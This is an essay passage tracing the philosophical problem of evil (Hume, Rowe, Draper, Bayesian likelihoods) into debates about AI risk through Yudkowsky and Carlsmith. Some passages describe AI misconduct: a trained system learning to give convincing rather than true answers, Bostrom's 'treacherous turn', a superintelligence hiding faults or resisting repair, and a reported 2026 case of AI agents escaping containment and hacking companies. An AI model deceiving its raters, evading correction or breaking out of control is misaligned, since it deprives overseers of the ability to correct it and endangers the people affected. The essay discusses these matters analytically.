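# The problem of evil and distrust of unguided outcomes in AI

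## What the problem of evil, providence and unguided outcomes are

The problem of evil is the argument that the suffering in the world counts against the existence of a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good. It is one of the oldest arguments in the philosophy of religion. Some writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence now draw a wider lesson from it. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential proponent of the view that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has examined Yudkowsky's outlook at length. Both start from the same facts about predators and parasites that trouble believers. They ask whether, if this suffering is a reason not to trust God, it is also a reason not to trust that AI will turn out well.

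### The argument and its two versions

The classical statement of the problem of evil appears in the *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. A character named Philo credits it to Epicurus, a Greek philosopher of the fourth and third centuries BC. If God wants to prevent evil but cannot, he is weak. If he can but does not want to, he is malicious. The last question is harder to answer: "Is he both able and willing? whence then is evil?"

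In the problem of evil, philosophers use "evil" to mean far more than wickedness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil* applies the word to any harm to a creature that can feel, any injustice and any loss through early death, as well as wrongdoing. Moral evil results from someone's misuse of free choice, as in murder or greed. Natural evil is suffering that no human choice caused, such as disease, earthquakes and predation. The border is not sharp, and the encyclopedia counts as moral evil both lung cancer from heavy smoking and the extra deaths from an earthquake when planners have built a city over a fault. The distinction also depends on blame rather than cause, so a flood due to pollution still counts as natural evil if the polluters could not reasonably have foreseen it. The article doesn't discuss AI, but a harmful AI system would resemble that flood,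 because people built it and perhaps none of them chose or foresaw the harm.

J. L. Mackie (1955), in *Evil and Omnipotence*, turned Epicurus's questions into a charge of contradiction. Theists hold that God is omnipotent, that God is wholly good, and that evil exists. These statements contradict one another only with further premises, so Mackie added two: a good thing always eliminates evil as far as it can, and there are no limits to what an omnipotent thing can do. A good and omnipotent being would therefore eliminate evil completely, so if any evil exists, that being does not. Philosophers call this the logical version of the problem. Mackie insisted that it was neither a scientific problem, which further observations might solve, nor a practical one, which a decision or an action might solve. Mackie does not draw the contrast with AI, but worry about AI differs on both counts, because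 people can gather evidence about AI systems and change what they build.

Proponents of the evidential version accept that God and evil might coexist, but argue that evil makes God's existence improbable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual procedure, which is to set aside all other considerations for or against God, start with a probability of 0.5 that he exists, and ask how far the facts about evil lower it. The American philosopher William Rowe made the best-known argument of this kind, citing particular cases of terrible suffering that seem to serve no good. Paul Draper instead compared belief in God with the hypothesis that no benevolent or malevolent nonhuman person is responsible for the condition of sentient beings on earth.

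### Why most of the debate moved to probability

The logical version of the problem of evil was dominant for a time after 1955. In the 1970s the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga replied to it with what he called the free will defence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Problem of Evil* sets out the steps of his argument.

Plantinga holds that a person acts freely only if no prior cause determines whether she acts or refrains. On this definition, God cannot cause people to choose rightly every time and also leave them free, because that is logically impossible, like making a round square. Plantinga takes omnipotence to be the power to do whatever is logically possible, so this inability is no defect in God. Mackie had already objected that if a person can freely choose the good once, it is logically possible for her to do so every time, and God could therefore have made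 people who always freely choose the good.

Plantinga agrees that a world of free people who never do wrong is possible, but he argues that God cannot bring it about alone, because it depends on what those people would freely do. Perhaps every free creature God could have made would have done wrong at least once. In that case God could not have had moral good without some moral evil, and if freedom is valuable enough, he had a good reason to create free creatures anyway. Plantinga suggests that free spirits, such as Satan and his followers, may have caused natural evil.

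Many readers find the appeal to spirits hard to accept. Carlsmith asks whose freedom killed the dinosaurs, and he reports with open disbelief the answer he finds in C. S. Lewis and the theologian David Bentley Hart, which is that demons were responsible. But the suggestion does not have to be believable to answer Mackie. He had said that God and evil cannot possibly coexist, and one consistent story in which they do is enough to refute him. In 1982 Mackie conceded that the problem of evil does not show the central doctrines of theism to be inconsistent, and added that "whether this offers a real solution of the problem is another question."

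The other question is the evidential one, which Hume had already raised two centuries earlier. His character Philo is willing to grant that human misery is compatible with infinite power and goodness, but tells his opponent Cleanthes that "A mere possible compatibility is not sufficient." Cleanthes must still show that a world with this mixture of good and evil gives grounds to infer a perfectly good maker.

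Some philosophers think the logical version of the problem was dismissed too early. In *Logical Arguments from Evil and Free Will Defences*, Graham Oppy quotes Brian Leftow's remark that people widely concede such arguments to be "dead", and agrees only about the argument that Mackie officially gave. Oppy points out that a theist who faces a valid argument has to reject one of its premises, and needs to find that premise less believable than its denial. A far-fetched story that is merely consistent with God's existence doesn't help her do that. He also constructs an argument that the free will defence cannot answer. It says that before creation there was only God, who is perfect. Since the universe is imperfect, God made the whole of reality less perfect by creating it, which a perfect being would not do. More recently, James Sterba has given a new argument that a good God is logically impossible.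 Mariña (2022), in *Is There a Right to Hope That God Exists?*, replies that he overlooks, among other things, how the conditions of agency differ between God and creatures.

So the logical version still has defenders. It matters much less than the evidential version for a comparison with AI, because a pessimist about AI need not think a good outcome is impossible. The disagreement is about how likely a good outcome is and what people may count as evidence.

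### Theodicy, defence and providence

Plantinga called his reply a defence, which has to establish less than a theodicy. A theodicy, from the Greek words for God and justice, is an account of the good reasons that God has, or plausibly has, for permitting evil, while a defence needs only a possible reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theodicy must fit common sense, accepted science and history, and plausible moral principles. A literal reading of Adam and Eve's fall conflicts with science and history, so it cannot serve as a theodicy, though it could serve in a defence. Derk Pereboom notes that the philosopher Peter van Inwagen asks more of a defence than Plantinga did, requiring a story with some real degree of credibility, which makes the boundary between the two a matter of degree.

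To justify suffering by some good that comes of it, a theodicist has to show both that the good outweighs the harm and that an omnipotent being could not have achieved the good without the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodicies* illustrates this with the proposal that God permits disasters so that people will grow closer to one another. Neighbours who rebuild after a tornado may become a community, but if a street party would have brought them together just as well, that good does not justify the tornado.

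In Hume's *Dialogues*, Demea, the most orthodox speaker, offers the familiar theodicy that God sets present evils right elsewhere in the universe and in some future existence, where people will finally see how everything fitted together. Cleanthes, who also believes in God, objects that supporting one hypothesis with another is "building entirely in the air", and that such conjectures can establish only that an opinion might be true. Hume doesn't make the comparison himself, but the same objection would apply to a person who excused the harms of a new technology by pointing to a future in which it has made up for them all.

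Demea's confidence rests on the doctrine of providence, which holds that God cares for the world and governs it toward the ends God intends. In *Providence*, the theologian David Fergusson describes this care and government as covering the natural world, the course of history and the circumstances of each individual life. Reformed theologians divide providence into preservation (God keeps creatures in existence), concurrence (God acts in and through what they do) and government (God directs them to their end).

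### Alignment and superintelligence

There is no such governor in the debate about AI, so the people who build the systems have to do the directing themselves. Alignment is their name for making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers, or humanity, intend or value.

The task is hard because engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They choose a design, gather a great deal of data and decide how to score what the system does. An automatic procedure then adjusts the system's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to improve its scores. The resulting system does well by the score, but the score may not measure quite what the engineers wanted. For example, if human raters grade a system's answers, the system may learn to give true answers, or it may learn to give answers that raters find convincing. Both get the same scores wherever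 the raters cannot tell the difference.

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual tasks, and nobody has built one yet. Superintelligence would make alignment more important because people usually deal with a faulty machine by noticing the fault and repairing it, and a system much cleverer than its makers might hide the fault or resist the repair. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls one form of this danger the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak but stops doing so once it becomes strong.

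In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher compares Bostrom's argument with skeptical theism, the view that our failure to see God's reason for allowing an evil is little evidence that there is none. He argues that accepting either argument limits what a person can still claim to know, so the comparison challenges pessimists about AI.

### Three meanings of "unguided"

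Broadly, Yudkowsky and Carlsmith distrust unguided outcomes, meaning results that no agent who cares about their goodness has steered toward. People arguing about AI use "unguided" in at least three senses. Much of the later argument depends on the following division, which is neither Hume's nor Carlsmith's.

One is nature without a designer. Hume's Philo observes that the machinery of animal bodies seems to aim only at survival and reproduction, with no provision for happiness as such. Darwin's theory later explained how such machinery could arise with no aim behind it. Even *Omission Theodicy* (2025), a paper written to justify God, grants that a Darwinian process is enough to explain why animals so often live in scarcity and why some of them eat others. Carlsmith means this kind of absence when he takes up the film-maker Werner Herzog's phrase about the "overwhelming indifference of Nature".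 He calls the plain denial of a good God "shallow atheism" and uses "deep atheism" for his larger subject, a fundamental mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence.

Technological development is unguided in another way. Companies, governments, investors and researchers each pursue their own goals, but no one directs the combined result. A company that would prefer to go slowly may hurry because its rivals are hurrying, and they may all end up with an outcome that none of them would have chosen. The history of arms races, markets and treaties is much better evidence about this kind of process than wasps and earthquakes are, and it includes cases in which people agreed to limits and kept to them.

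Another case is a trained AI system whose goals nobody chose directly. Mackie described a similar case in 1955, when he asked whether an omnipotent God could make beings that he could not afterwards control. He noted that machines may well escape their makers' control, although nobody thinks they have free will. A mechanic who does not fully understand his materials "thus determines, though he may not foresee, his machine's actions." Mackie had ordinary machinery in mind, but his description fits a trained AI system better than the machines of his day, because developers fix the data and the scoring and still have to run tests to find out what they have made.

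Epicurus's questions about God raise no paradox when we ask them of an AI developer. She may well be willing to prevent harm but unable to, since nobody supposes that she is omnipotent. Unlike nature, she cares how things turn out and can test the system, retrain it or decline to release it. Whether she can do these things well enough is a question about engineering and institutions, which evidence about animal suffering can't settle.

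Someone can therefore think nature is wholly indifferent and still expect alignment to succeed, or believe in providence and still fear what a careless laboratory will release. One remaining question is whether the inference from the world's suffering also applies to AI, and if so, to which of these unguided things. Another is whether optimists about AI are forecasting from evidence or offering a secular theodicy when they explain present harms as necessary for a future that will make up for them.

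## From observed suffering to an indifferent universe

Writers who extend the problem of evil to AI draw on its evidential version, which is an inference from effects to causes. The evidence is the mixture of pain and pleasure in the lives of people and animals, and the best account of the origin of living things is the one that makes that mixture least surprising. Hume's Philo and several later philosophers argue that, on the best account, the cause of living things has no concern for how they fare.

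### Philo's four hypotheses

In Part X of the *Dialogues*, Hume has Philo describe a world in which the strong prey on the weak, insects breed on the bodies of larger animals, and still smaller insects torment those insects. Philo concedes that some things, such as music and beauty, please us without helping us survive, but he contrasts them with the pains of gout and toothache, which can be dreadful even when the injury is slight. Cleanthes answers that pleasure is far more common than pain, with about a hundred enjoyments for every vexation. Philo doubts this, because pain is often more intense and lasts longer, and because nobody can add up the pains and pleasures of every person and animal. He then argues that the total doesn't matter, because even a surplus of happiness is not what we would expect from a being of infinite power, wisdom and goodness, who could have left out misery altogether.

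In Part XI Philo turns to causes. He first considers the Manichean view, on which a good power and an evil power are fighting over the world. It accounts for the mixture of good and ill better than belief in one good God does. But a war between two such powers ought to leave marks, and nature follows the same laws everywhere. Philo then lists four possibilities for the first causes of the universe:

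- they are perfectly good;
- they are perfectly malicious;
- they are opposed, some good and some malicious;
- they are neither good nor malicious.

He says that a world mixing good and evil can never prove that its causes are purely good or purely malicious, and that the steadiness of natural laws counts against a conflict between good and malicious causes. He therefore finds the last possibility, that the causes are neither good nor malicious, "by far the most probable". On this view, the source of all things has "no more regard to good above ill than to heat above cold".

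Philo eliminates the other possibilities rather quickly. A perfectly good cause with limited power might also produce a mixed world, so the mixture counts against perfect goodness only if we assume the cause is also omnipotent, as theists do. The last possibility is also broader than the others, because it covers both a mindless cause and an indifferent mind.

Howard-Snyder (1994), in *Theism, The Hypothesis of Indifference, and the Biological Role of Pain*, criticises a modern descendant of this argument, but first explains why Philo's method is a good one. Philo compares hypotheses by how well they account for good and evil together, so a believer cannot object that he ignores the good. He only has to show that such a world would be more likely if its cause were indifferent than if God existed, without working out exactly how likely it would be if God existed. Indifference also need not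 be probable in itself. If it is incompatible with God's existence and more probable, then the probability that God exists is below one half.

Howard-Snyder also finds a gap in the argument. Philo suggests that pain and pleasure exist to keep animals alive, but he never explains why that should favour an indifferent cause over a good one.

### Darwin's wasps and Rowe's fawn

Charles Darwin took a more hesitant view in a letter to the American botanist Asa Gray on 22 May 1860, six months after publishing *On the Origin of Species*. He said he had not meant to write atheistically, but he could not see the evidence of design and kindness that others saw all around them: "There seems to me too much misery in the world." His main example was the Ichneumonidae, a family of wasps whose larvae feed inside the living bodies of caterpillars. He could not persuade himself that a good and omnipotent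 God had expressly designed them to do so, and he therefore saw no need to believe that God had expressly designed the eye either.

Darwin did not conclude that the universe is indifferent. He could not accept that everything, and human nature in particular, is the result of "brute force". He was inclined to think that someone had designed the laws of nature and left the details, good or bad, to chance. The idea did not satisfy him, and he compared people speculating about the question to a dog speculating about the mind of Newton.

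Darwin's compromise treats natural laws as indifferent but leaves open whether their author is indifferent too. He noted that lightning kills good and bad men alike through natural laws. He also allowed that an omniscient Creator might have designed those laws and foreseen every consequence. But a Creator who foresaw the parasitic wasps chose the laws knowing they would produce them, so Philo's question about misery arises again.

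Rowe built his argument on a single animal. A lightning strike starts a forest fire, which burns a fawn so badly that it lies in agony for five days before it dies. Fawns have no free will to misuse, and in Rowe's story no human being is to blame. Rowe (2006), in *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil*, looks back on the argument he first published in 1979. He calls an evil pointless if God could have prevented it without losing some greater good or having to permit something equally bad or worse. The argument then runs as follows:

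1. There are probably pointless evils, and the fawn's suffering is one example.
2. If God exists, no evil is pointless.
3. Therefore God probably does not exist.

Most theists accept the second premise, so the dispute is about the first. Rowe supports it by arguing that since we can see no reason for the fawn's suffering, there is probably none. He asks what good could require an all-powerful being to let the fawn suffer for five days rather than fewer or none. The greatest good he can think of is eternal life in the presence of God, and that does not seem to require the fawn's suffering. Skeptical theists reject this inference because they think that even if God had reasons, we probably couldn't understand them.

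Rowe thinks a person can follow the argument and still reasonably believe in God if they have stronger evidence that God exists, such as a personal experience of God. That person could reasonably conclude that some unknown good justifies the fawn's suffering. Rowe's conclusion applies to people without such evidence.

### Draper's comparison

In his 1989 article *Pain and Pleasure: An Evidential Problem for Theists*, Draper returned to Philo's method and compared theism with his hypothesis of indifference, which denies that any nonhuman person, kind or cruel, is responsible for how sentient beings fare. His argument does not depend on any evil being pointless. His data are everything we have observed about pain and pleasure. The pains include grief as well as broken limbs, and the pleasures include friendship and Mozart as well as a swim on a hot day.

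Draper's main idea, as Howard-Snyder sets it out, is that pain and pleasure mostly follow biology. Much of both is biologically useful, meaning it helps an organism survive or reproduce, and not just by accident. Draper first considers useful pain and pleasure in human beings. Our hearts and lungs serve biological goals, and if nobody who cared about our welfare made us, we have no reason to expect pain and pleasure to be different, even though pain is bad in itself and pleasure is good. If God made us, we do have a reason, because God would permit pain only for a morally good purpose and could have made creatures that survive without it. We would therefore be less confident in advance that pain would occur where it helps us survive.

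Animal suffering adds to the difficulty. God might permit human pain because it plays some part in our moral lives, but pain cannot play that part for a creature incapable of moral choice. Draper thinks this gives theists some reason to expect God to spare animals pain.

Draper then says that nearly all pain that does an organism no good is of two kinds. One kind results from a bodily malfunction, as in terminal cancer. The other is normally useful but occurs where it cannot help, as when someone burns to death. Draper argues that this is just what we should expect if pain is fundamentally biological, whereas theism would lead us to expect happier creatures and some visible connection between suffering and goods such as justice and virtue.

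### Prior odds and likelihoods

Draper's claim is that one hypothesis predicts the observations much better than another. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, tells us what such a claim is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives a form of it for two rival hypotheses:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

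The odds of indifference over theism are the probability of indifference divided by the probability of theism. The prior odds are the odds before we consider the evidence in question, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true, and the likelihood ratio is one hypothesis's likelihood divided by the other's. If I stands for indifference, T for theism and O for the observations about pain and pleasure, and the upright bar means "given", the rule becomes:

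P(I | O) / P(T | O) = [P(I) / P(T)] × [P(O | I) / P(O | T)]

A likelihood is the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis, and it is easy to confuse with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with American deaths in the year 2000. About 57 per cent of the people who died were 75 or older, but only about 8 per cent of people of that age died. Likewise, "this much suffering is likely if the universe is indifferent" is a different claim from "the universe is likely to be indifferent, given this much suffering". To get from the first claim to the second, we need the prior probability that the universe is indifferent.

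Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that someone starts out thinking indifference and theism equally probable, so that the prior odds are 1 to 1. She judges that the observed pattern of pain and pleasure has a probability of 0.5 if the universe is indifferent and 0.05 if God exists. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.05, which is 10, so she should now think indifference ten times as probable as theism. Other people might accept her likelihoods and start from different priors:

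| Prior odds (indifference to theism) | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 10 | 100 to 1 |
| 1 to 1 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 to 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 to 100 | 10 | 1 to 10 |

All four people have changed their odds by the same factor in the same direction. The last still thinks theism is ten times as probable as indifference, and she has made no mistake in her reasoning.

If indifference is ten times as probable as theism, theism can have a probability of at most one eleventh, or about 9 per cent, because the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. But indifference may still be improbable. It might have a probability of 0.2 and theism 0.02, with the remaining 0.78 going to other possibilities, such as a creator with mixed motives. Draper's *Atheism and Agnosticism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the same general point. If some rival is many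 times more probable than theism, then theism is very probably false, but the rival may be false too.

Nobody has measured the real likelihoods. Draper uses "probability" to mean the degree of confidence a fully rational person would have in her epistemic situation, meaning everything she has to go on at the time. The probability can therefore differ from person to person, and several replies to Draper rely on this.

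### Replies to Draper

Howard-Snyder challenges the likelihoods directly. He points out that neither hypothesis alone gives us reason to expect pain to be useful. Draper gets that expectation by generalising from other parts of the body, such as the heart and lungs, and theists can make the same generalisation. Draper's argument then depends on whether theism gives us a special reason to expect pain to be an exception.

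Draper's reason is that, for all we know, God's purposes in permitting pain and pleasure rule out their being biologically useful. Howard-Snyder replies that we can easily think of purposes that don't rule this out. For instance, God might create pleasure because it is good in itself and also make it useful. Even if theism made useful pain a little surprising, he doubts that the effect would be large. He imagines a teacher with 51 female and 49 male students who knows only that one of them, Pat, is coming to see her. She has some reason to bet that Pat is a woman, but not enough to assert it.

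On animals, Howard-Snyder replies that Draper's premises support a weaker conclusion than the one Draper draws. If some of God's reasons for permitting human pain cannot apply to animals, we might expect animals to suffer somewhat less than we do. To expect them not to suffer at all, we would need grounds for thinking that God has no other reasons for permitting their pain. Howard-Snyder also sees no reason why pain that serves no biological end could not have both a biological explanation and a moral purpose. He thinks a reasonable non-believer who fully understood Draper might judge the two likelihoods equal, or be unable to compare them.

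These objections seriously weaken Draper's claim about useful pain, but they seem less effective when the pain is useless. The nerves that make a cook drop a hot pan also torment a woman trapped in a burning house. We would not expect an indifferent process to switch them off, but an omnipotent being who loved her could do so without making her less likely to survive. For her pain to be unsurprising on theism, some further good has to depend on it. Howard-Snyder argues that such goods may exist and be too complex for us to grasp, so here his case relies on the same limits of human understanding that skeptical theists cite against Rowe.

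Pain and pleasure are only part of what we know about the world, so a theist might accept Draper's likelihoods and appeal to other evidence. According to Silver (2002), Alvin Plantinga, who developed the free will defence, argues that a person can grant that the facts about pain favour a godless hypothesis and still rationally believe in God, because religious experience also has weight. Silver argues that this reply fails. According to a summary published by Internet Infidels, an organisation that promotes naturalism online, Draper answers that Plantinga has not shown most theistic belief to be safe from the argument, and that the argument could be significant even if such belief were safe.

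Draper's comparison can be correct without settling whether God exists, because other evidence also affects the odds. Under Bayes' rule, each new body of evidence multiplies the odds, provided that we work out its likelihoods given the earlier evidence. Suppose that Draper's evidence favours indifference by 10 to 1 and everything else a person knows favours theism by 20 to 1 (both figures are invented). If the person starts from even odds, theism ends up twice as probable as indifference.

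**Theism's prior.** Draper's argument compares theism with a rival hypothesis that is at least as plausible before the evidence is considered. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article contains a related argument that depends almost entirely on prior probability. It compares belief in an omnipotent, omniscient and morally perfect God with what he calls source physicalism, the view that the physical world came first and produced all minds. If source physicalism starts out many times more probable, and the total evidence does not favour God over it, then such a God very probably does not exist. Draper acknowledges that both premises are controversial.

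The philosopher Robin Le Poidevin doubts that we can make such judgements about theism and atheism in general. A less specific claim has more ways of being true and is to that extent more probable before we consider any evidence, but nobody can show that theism in its broadest sense is more specific than its denial. Draper replies that we may still compare theism with one definite kind of atheism. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't give a number for the prior probability, and someone who starts out finding theism much more plausible can accept Draper's likelihoods and remain a theist.

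Believers usually add other claims to the belief that an omnipotent and perfectly good being exists. They may believe that there is life after death, or that the good for which God permits suffering will appear at the end of time, and these additions can make suffering much less surprising. The skeptical theist Stephen Wykstra argued this way. Rowe replied by distinguishing restricted theism, the claim only that such a being exists, from expanded theism, which adds religious claims that do not follow from it. He grants that the facts about suffering may not make some expanded versions improbable, but says that anyone who defends one of those versions has changed the question.

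The additions also have a price, which a rule of probability makes exact. The likelihood of theism is an average of its likelihood with the added story and its likelihood without it, and the weight on each is how probable the story is, or is not, if God exists. Suppose that the observed suffering has a probability of 0.5 if God exists and the story is true, but only 0.05 if God exists and the story is false. If the story has a probability of 0.1 given God's existence, the overall likelihood is:

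(0.1 × 0.5) + (0.9 × 0.05) = 0.095

The likelihood ratio in favour of indifference falls from 10 to a little over 5. If the story has a probability of 0.9, the overall likelihood rises to 0.455 and the ratio falls to about 1.1, which is hardly any evidence. So a theist who finds a story that would explain the suffering must also show that God's existence would make the story likely.

Draper claims that such stories do not significantly raise the likelihood of theism. Peter van Inwagen replies that we cannot tell how probable some of them are, so we cannot make the comparison at all. *Defending the Hypothesis of Indifference* defends Draper against van Inwagen and another critic, William Alston. Howard-Snyder is surely right that the same rules must apply to both hypotheses. We need a story about how useful pain might arise in an indifferent universe to see that it fits there, so Draper cannot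 object when theists tell their own stories.

### What an indifferent cause implies about the future

If Draper is right that the likelihood ratio is large, his argument supports an indifferent universe but not a hostile one. *Skeptical Demonism* shows this by testing the hypothesis of a perfectly malicious creator alongside that of a perfectly good one. If the mixture of good and ill is less likely on both hypotheses than on indifference, we have a reason not to accept either. Music, play and the pleasure of a cool swim count against a perfectly malicious creator, just as toothache counts against a perfectly good one. Parasitic wasps are therefore not enough to show that nature is against us, because the good in the world is also evidence.

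None of these philosophers was writing about AI. Draper's hypothesis covers only nonhuman persons, so it is compatible with any view about how well the people who build AI systems will do their work.

A process can be indifferent to us without being likely to harm us. Darwin's lightning is indifferent, since it strikes good and bad men alike, yet it kills very few people in a given year. We can't estimate a person's risk from that indifference. We would need to know how often storms pass over, whether she is out in the open and whether her house has a lightning conductor.

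The point holds even if we are certain that a process is indifferent. Suppose such a process has a thousand equally likely outcomes. If 900 of them are good for us, the chance of a good outcome is 90 per cent, and if only one is good, it is 0.1 per cent. The process is equally indifferent in both cases, and the chances differ only because the share of good outcomes differs.

As a source for that missing figure, the history of life gives poor support to a forecast of near-certain disaster. It is the record of one indifferent process, which produced terrible suffering on an enormous scale but also everything that Cleanthes counted among his hundred enjoyments.

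Draper's argument for the hypothesis of indifference can undermine one reason for expecting AI to turn out well, the belief that a benevolent power watches over the world. But losing that reason does not give anyone a reason to expect the worst. To predict catastrophe from indifference, a pessimist also needs the premise that good outcomes are rare among those an unguided process could produce. Yudkowsky has argued for such a premise.

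## How Yudkowsky and Carlsmith carried the argument over to AI

Philo and Draper argued that the suffering in the world points to a cause that is indifferent to it. Yudkowsky takes that indifference for granted and asks how an atheist should think about the future. He answered in *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008), an essay about a thought experiment he had invented to "smash my own optimism". By then he had decided that optimism had badly misled him about AI, and that it came from a reluctance to accept that things could really go wrong.

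### A world with no God in its rules

Yudkowsky begins with the God he believed in as a child in an Orthodox Jewish family. That God did not do everything people asked, and nobody expected him to fetch a lemonade from the refrigerator. Yudkowsky still thinks a kind and powerful helper might have good reasons to hold back, because people who got whatever they wanted at once would never have to plan or act. But as a child he assumed that God would step in past some threshold of horror. Loving parents may want their toddler to become self-reliant, but hardly any would let a car run the toddler over. Yudkowsky's clearest example of something past the threshold is true death, the complete destruction of a mind. When a believer says God never intervenes, however bad things get, Yudkowsky suspects she is protecting her belief from refutation.

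Skeptical theists would answer that we cannot tell where the threshold lies. Yudkowsky's next step does not depend on where it is, because he asks what a world without one would be like.

Yudkowsky uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each alive or dead. The same rules update every cell at each step. A cell with exactly three living neighbours is alive at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell is dead. These simple rules allow a large enough grid to carry out any computation a computer can. Yudkowsky infers that a grid could in principle contain beings who think and feel.

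If God exists, nobody could safely use such a program to torture those beings, because God could change the computer's transistors. So Yudkowsky asks what follows mathematically from a given starting pattern and the rules. The answer is as fixed as a sum in arithmetic, and God could not change it without doing something logically impossible. Plantinga's free will defence places the same limit on omnipotence.

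In the world the answer describes, each state follows from the one before, and nothing checks whether the result is fair. Conscious wolves might eat conscious cows without thinking it wrong. People would fall ill because viruses had evolved too, and their illnesses would teach them nothing. A Genghis Khan could murder a million people, grow rich and live much more happily than average. His victims might be wholly innocent and call for help, but help would come only if the right cells happened to be alive. Yudkowsky then tells his readers that this is the world they live in.

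Yudkowsky's thought experiment can't prove that God is absent, since he leaves God out of the rules at the start. He means it for readers who already disbelieve in God but have not noticed everything that follows from this. It also makes the Khan look safer than he would be. The rules of the grid allow resistance as well as torture, so the Khan's subjects might form alliances, write laws and depose him. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that anyone would defy the Khan, but this is a judgement about politics and does not follow from the absence of God.

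### Outcomes that atheists treat as forbidden

Yudkowsky argues that many atheists still reason as if certain things were "not allowed". His main example is the Second World War. If Hitler's parents had had sex an hour earlier, a different sperm might have fertilised the egg. People find it hard to believe that millions of lives depended on something so small, and they argue that another leader would have taken Hitler's place and the war would have happened anyway. From his own reading, Yudkowsky thinks that Hitler's personality drove most of the events, often against the advice of his generals. He concludes that people think otherwise mainly because they refuse to accept that the universe could make so little sense.

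Yudkowsky finds the same attitude among people who call themselves rationalists, a community much influenced by his writing whose members try to reason more accurately. Some of them trust "positive-sum games" (dealings from which everyone can gain), and others trust democracy or technology. He says these things have become sacred to them, which shows in their conviction that the trusted thing can never lead to anything really bad, or at least not without some compensation. So they assume that history cannot turn from shared gains to shared losses, that modern liberal democracies will never legalise torture, and that no single invention could do more harm than all the good technology has done so far. In each case he asks what would prevent it. He admits that he once believed human extinction was not allowed.

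This is a good challenge to anyone who thinks a catastrophe is impossible, but a much weaker one to someone who thinks it improbable and can give reasons. A historian might argue that German resentment after 1918 and the slump of the 1930s made another war likely under almost any leader. She may be wrong, but her claim is about causes and doesn't depend on a divine plan. Similarly, a person can trust technology because of its record and stop trusting it when the record changes. Yudkowsky partly allows for this by treating probability as a separate question. He says people aren't ready to argue about it until they can picture at least one lawful universe in which the dreadful thing happens.

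### How Yudkowsky changed his mind about AI

Yudkowsky hoped that AI would eventually make the world safer. Near the end of the essay, he imagines a superintelligence that could treat the dangers that now kill people as ordinary problems, and a future in which children may still burn their fingers but no car ever runs them over. But people have to build the superintelligence first, in a world where a single serious mistake may be impossible to recover from.

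Yudkowsky had not always seen the difficulty. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls looking forward as a young man to the Singularity, when minds smarter than ours would emerge and transform the world. He accepted that nanotechnology, or molecular-scale engineering, might wipe out humanity. But he believed that if humanity survived, the Singularity would come and would be too intelligent to go wrong. He later accepted that somebody would have to work on what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for us, but he still did not feel that the work could fail. He compares himself to a teenager who would never claim to be indestructible but doesn't bother to wear a seat belt.

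In late 2002, Yudkowsky worked out what the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have done, and saw that it would have been a catastrophe. He concluded that "Nature was allowed to kill me." A researcher might follow the rules of science, mean well and run the best project in the field, and everyone might still die, because even the best project might not be good enough.

The same essay contains an early version of the premise that good outcomes are rare. Yudkowsky writes that when he tried to explain "the smallness of the target in the search space" to other AI designers, they would ask how he could be so sure they would not win the lottery. He thought very few of the systems a designer might build without full understanding would be safe. His new rule was not to go ahead until he knew that doing so was safe. When a commenter asked whether he was demanding total certainty, he said no. He wanted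 a precise definition of the safety property and a mathematical proof that the system had it at the start.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments that other groups would not wait. He argued that a commitment to safety offers no protection either, because "if somebody else launches the first AGI, it kills you just the same." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.) Another commenter thought the rule would have delayed almost any powerful technology, perhaps even the water wheel. Both had a point. Caution doesn't guarantee a good outcome any more than good intentions do, and the choice between haste and delay depends on how dangerous the technology is and who else is building it.

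Yudkowsky has since become far more pessimistic. In April 2022, in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' summary (2025), the book's central claim is that whoever builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Looking back a year later, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) pointed to AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that had broken loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July.

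In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that anything could happen, but the title of the 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts a specific outcome. The Game of Life thought experiment doesn't justify that prediction. He also needs to show that good outcomes are a small target among the possible ones, and to give a reason to think AI developers will miss it. The incidents of 2026 are at least the right kind of evidence, because they involve trained AI systems and the people who failed to contain them, although an agent that hacks a company is far less dangerous than one that kills everybody.

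### Carlsmith's argument from priors

Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), tries to identify the source of Yudkowsky's pessimism. He finds three ingredients:

1. shallow atheism, the bare denial that a good God exists;
2. "scout mindset", the wish to see things as they are and not as one would like them to be;
3. a rule of thumb about prior probabilities, on which a good state of affairs is a particular state of affairs and is therefore improbable until there is evidence for it.

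Together they produce deep atheism, which extends the distrust from God to nature, human institutions and intelligence itself.

If a perfect God made everything, then whatever exists must be good at some level, even when nobody can see how. The first ingredient removes that guarantee. Without God, something that exists may still be good, but we need some reason to think so, and the second ingredient stops us from using our hopes as that reason.

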